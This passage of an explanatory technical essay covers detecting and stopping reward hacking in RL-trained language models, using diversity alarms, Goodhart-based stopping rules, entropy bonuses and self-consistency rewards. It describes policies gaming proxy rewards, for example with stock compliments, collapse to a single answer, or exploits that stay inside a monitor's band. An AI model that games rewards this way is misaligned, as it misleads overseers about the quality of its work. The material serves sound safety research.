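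Verma's catalog of failures separates entropy collapse from reward hacking through repetition. The signs of entropy collapse are falling entropy and near-identical outputs. For reward hacking through repetition, Verma lists a flat or rising reward, rising KL divergence and a falling score from a separate judge, but does not list entropy. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, makes the same distinction and prescribes a diversity probe for mode collapse and human preference ratings for reward hacking.

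### An alarm that triggers a gold check

Even an unreliable alarm could be useful if it is used only to decide when to make a better measurement. Suppose a team trains a chat model with the following rule. The numbers in this example are invented.

Every 50 steps, the policy answers the same 200 prompts eight times each, at the same temperature. The prompts stay fixed because changing them can change the measured diversity. The team measures embedding diversity among the eight answers to each prompt and averages the results. It uses ten earlier runs that human raters found sound to set a normal range for the change in diversity over each interval. Any change outside that range triggers a gold check. This includes an unusual rise, because exploiting a rare flaw can at first make outputs more varied.

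In a gold check, people compare 1,000 answers from the current checkpoint with the reference model's answers, and do the same for the previous checkpoint. The difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the current checkpoint's win rate is more than 4 points lower, the team stops training and goes back to the previous checkpoint.

| Step | Proxy reward | Diversity | Change | Band for the change | True win rate | Alarm |
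|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | | | 50% | |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.10 to 0.00 | 58% | |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.05 to +0.01 | 64% | yes |
| 150 | 2.0 | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.03 to +0.01 | 68% | |
| 200 | 2.3 | 0.32 | −0.01 | −0.02 to +0.01 | 70% | |
| 250 | 2.6 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.02 to +0.01 | 65% | yes |
| 300 | 2.9 | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.02 to +0.01 | 56% | yes |
| 350 | 3.1 | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.02 to +0.01 | 47% | |

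The team sees the true win rates only when it runs a check, which we assume is exact for simplicity. After the alarm at step 100, the team runs a check and finds that the win rate rose from 58% to 64%, so it continues training. After the alarm at step 250, it finds that the win rate fell from 70% at step 200 to 65%, so it returns to the step 200 checkpoint. If the team hadn't rated that checkpoint, the 65% would have looked like an improvement over the 64% at step 100.

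The team could instead stop at the first alarm, or ignore diversity and check on a schedule. Scheduled checks need fewer new ratings, because the checkpoint used for comparison already has them. The last column of the next table covers a second version of the run. In that version, the policy exploits the reward after step 200 by using a stock closing, and diversity stays inside its band.

| Rule | Stops at step | Win rate of the policy kept | Human comparisons | Win rate if the exploit leaves diversity in the band |
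|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alarm | 100 | 64% | 0 | 64% |
| Check gold at each alarm | 250 | 70% | 4,000 | 47% |
| Check gold every 50 steps | 250 | 70% | 5,000 | 70% |
| Check gold every 100 steps | 300 | 70% | 3,000 | 70% |
| Check every 200 steps, at each alarm and at the end | 250 | 70% | 4,000 | 70% |

Stopping as soon as an alarm goes off requires no ratings, but it gives up 6 points of quality if the alarm is false. False alarms would be common if real alarms were like the flags in Abahana's experiment, where five out of six were wrong. Checking only after an alarm works well unless an exploit fails to trigger one, in which case the team keeps a policy worse than the reference model.

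In this example, a plain check every 100 steps was cheaper than the alarm and caught both exploits, though it was a little lucky that quality peaked at a step the schedule covered. The alarm is more useful in long runs. Over 2,000 steps, checking every 100 steps takes 20,000 comparisons, while each alarm leads to 2,000 at most, so the alarm saves money if it goes off fewer than ten times. A team that also wants protection from silent exploits should keep an infrequent schedule and run the next check early if an alarm goes off.

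The band is the hardest part to get right. Setting it requires earlier runs of the same kind, with ratings good enough to show that those runs were sound. A change of model, prompt set or optimizer could make the band obsolete, and a team with only two or three audited runs won't know how much healthy runs vary.

### A stopping rule without diversity

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the proxy reward and an assumption about how wrong it can be. The agents act in environments with a finite number of states. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point in space, and a reward function is a direction in that space in which expected reward rises.

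Suppose the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Moving along the proxy's direction raises the true reward as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. But the set of possible policies has edges, and when training reaches one, it has to turn and follow that edge. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's. If so, the true reward then falls while the proxy still rises.

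The rule stops training before the first move for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only the part that a policy can affect. Say |R| is 1 and θ is 30 degrees, so the threshold is 0.5. If three successive moves would gain 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 per unit of distance, training stops before the third. That move makes an angle of about 66 degrees with the proxy, so it could make one of 96 degrees with the true reward, which would then fall by 0.11 per unit. In the most favorable case the angle is only 36 degrees and the true reward rises by 0.80 per unit. The rule gives up that possible gain to exclude the loss.

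Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule and the correct angle, this fall never occurred. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

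These experiments also show that an entropy alarm could perform poorly. One of the two training methods increased optimization pressure by shrinking an entropy bonus, so its policies became more predictable as pressure rose, whether or not the true reward eventually fell. The true reward did not fall in about four in five of all the experiments, so most alarms for declining entropy would have been false.

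Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The states are all the texts the model could have written so far, and the distance between two policies depends on how often each one reaches every state. Karwowski and colleagues say sampling could approximate these frequencies, but the estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation. The developer also needs an upper bound on θ. If the bound is too low, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the policy does as badly as with no stopping rule. One way to estimate θ is to have experts judge the true reward, so this method too depends on some gold measurements.

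### Paying the policy to stay varied

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that training puts optimization pressure on any diagnostic used as a stopping signal or as part of the loss, and that the diagnostic may then stop measuring what it used to. The pressure is much stronger if a team responds to falling entropy by adding it to the reward than if it uses entropy only to decide when to stop, because a term in the loss changes the policy at every step, while a stopping rule chooses among a few checkpoints.

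Suppose a proxy gives a score of 1.0 to each of four sound closing sentences and 1.5 to each of four wordings of one empty compliment. At the start, the policy splits nearly all its probability equally among the sound closings, for an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Training maximizes average proxy reward plus 0.1 times entropy, with no KL penalty. The optimal policy gives each closing a probability proportional to exp(reward/0.1), so each wording of the compliment is e⁵, or 148, times as likely as each sound closing. Under this policy, the compliment ends 99.3% of answers, and entropy is 1.43 nats, slightly higher than at the start.

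Without the bonus, the policy might well have settled on one wording, and an entropy alarm might then have detected the exploit. The bonus prevented that drop in entropy but not the exploit. Increasing the bonus to 0.5 would cut the compliment's share to 73%, but it would equally weaken the policy's preference for closings that really were better. Measuring entropy over meanings instead of strings would detect this case, though a policy trained on that measure could learn to vary the meaning of some irrelevant remark.

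In Verma's runs with a search agent, a small entropy bonus did not prevent collapse, and a large one made the outputs incoherent. Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure on entropy changes during training while the bonus does not. One series of runs is limited evidence for this, and the conclusion doesn't apply to methods that adjust as training proceeds. Jin and colleagues, for instance, held entropy steady in their mathematics runs.

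### Paying the policy to agree with itself

Some training methods reward the loss of diversity directly. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without showing it any correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer earned 1 if it matched the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. The average proxy reward is therefore the share of answers that match the most common one (0.375 if 12 of the 32 do), and the model can always raise it by becoming less varied.

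This works at first because the most common answer is often right. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on held-out competition problems as one trained with the correct answers. On the third, the harder DAPO set, accuracy rose at a similar rate, then collapsed somewhere between steps 400 and 600. The proxy reward and the KL divergence jumped at the same time. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

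Policy entropy would have been badly misleading here. If a response has 300 random tokens with an entropy of 5 nats each and 10 predictable ones at the end, the average is 4.8 nats, more than ten times the 0.42 at which Verma's coding agent started. Distinct-n would also be high. The final answers had lost diversity, and a developer would have to compare them across problems to see it.

The text before the answer can also make sense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two responses from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both responses give 0 as the final answer and earn full reward.

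Comparing answers to a single problem would have been less informative, because agreement also rises when a model learns. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of answers that agreed while a Qwen model trained on problems from AIME 2024. The share rose much faster when the reward was based on majority voting than when it was based on the correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. An alarm needs this kind of difference in speed, but majority voting rewards agreement, so the result may not carry over to other rewards.

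Shafayat and colleagues also saw nearly complete agreement without a collapse when they trained the model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, again without the correct answers. For almost every problem, the model settled on one response, and accuracy stayed high. They suspect that with so few problems, the model soon agreed with itself on all of them and had nothing more to gain from giving every problem the same answer.

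Two remedies worked without measuring diversity. One set the labels once, before training, by a vote among the original model's answers, and kept them fixed. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The labels still contained mistakes, but the policy could no longer change the labels by giving the same answer more often.

The researchers' other remedy was to set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best.
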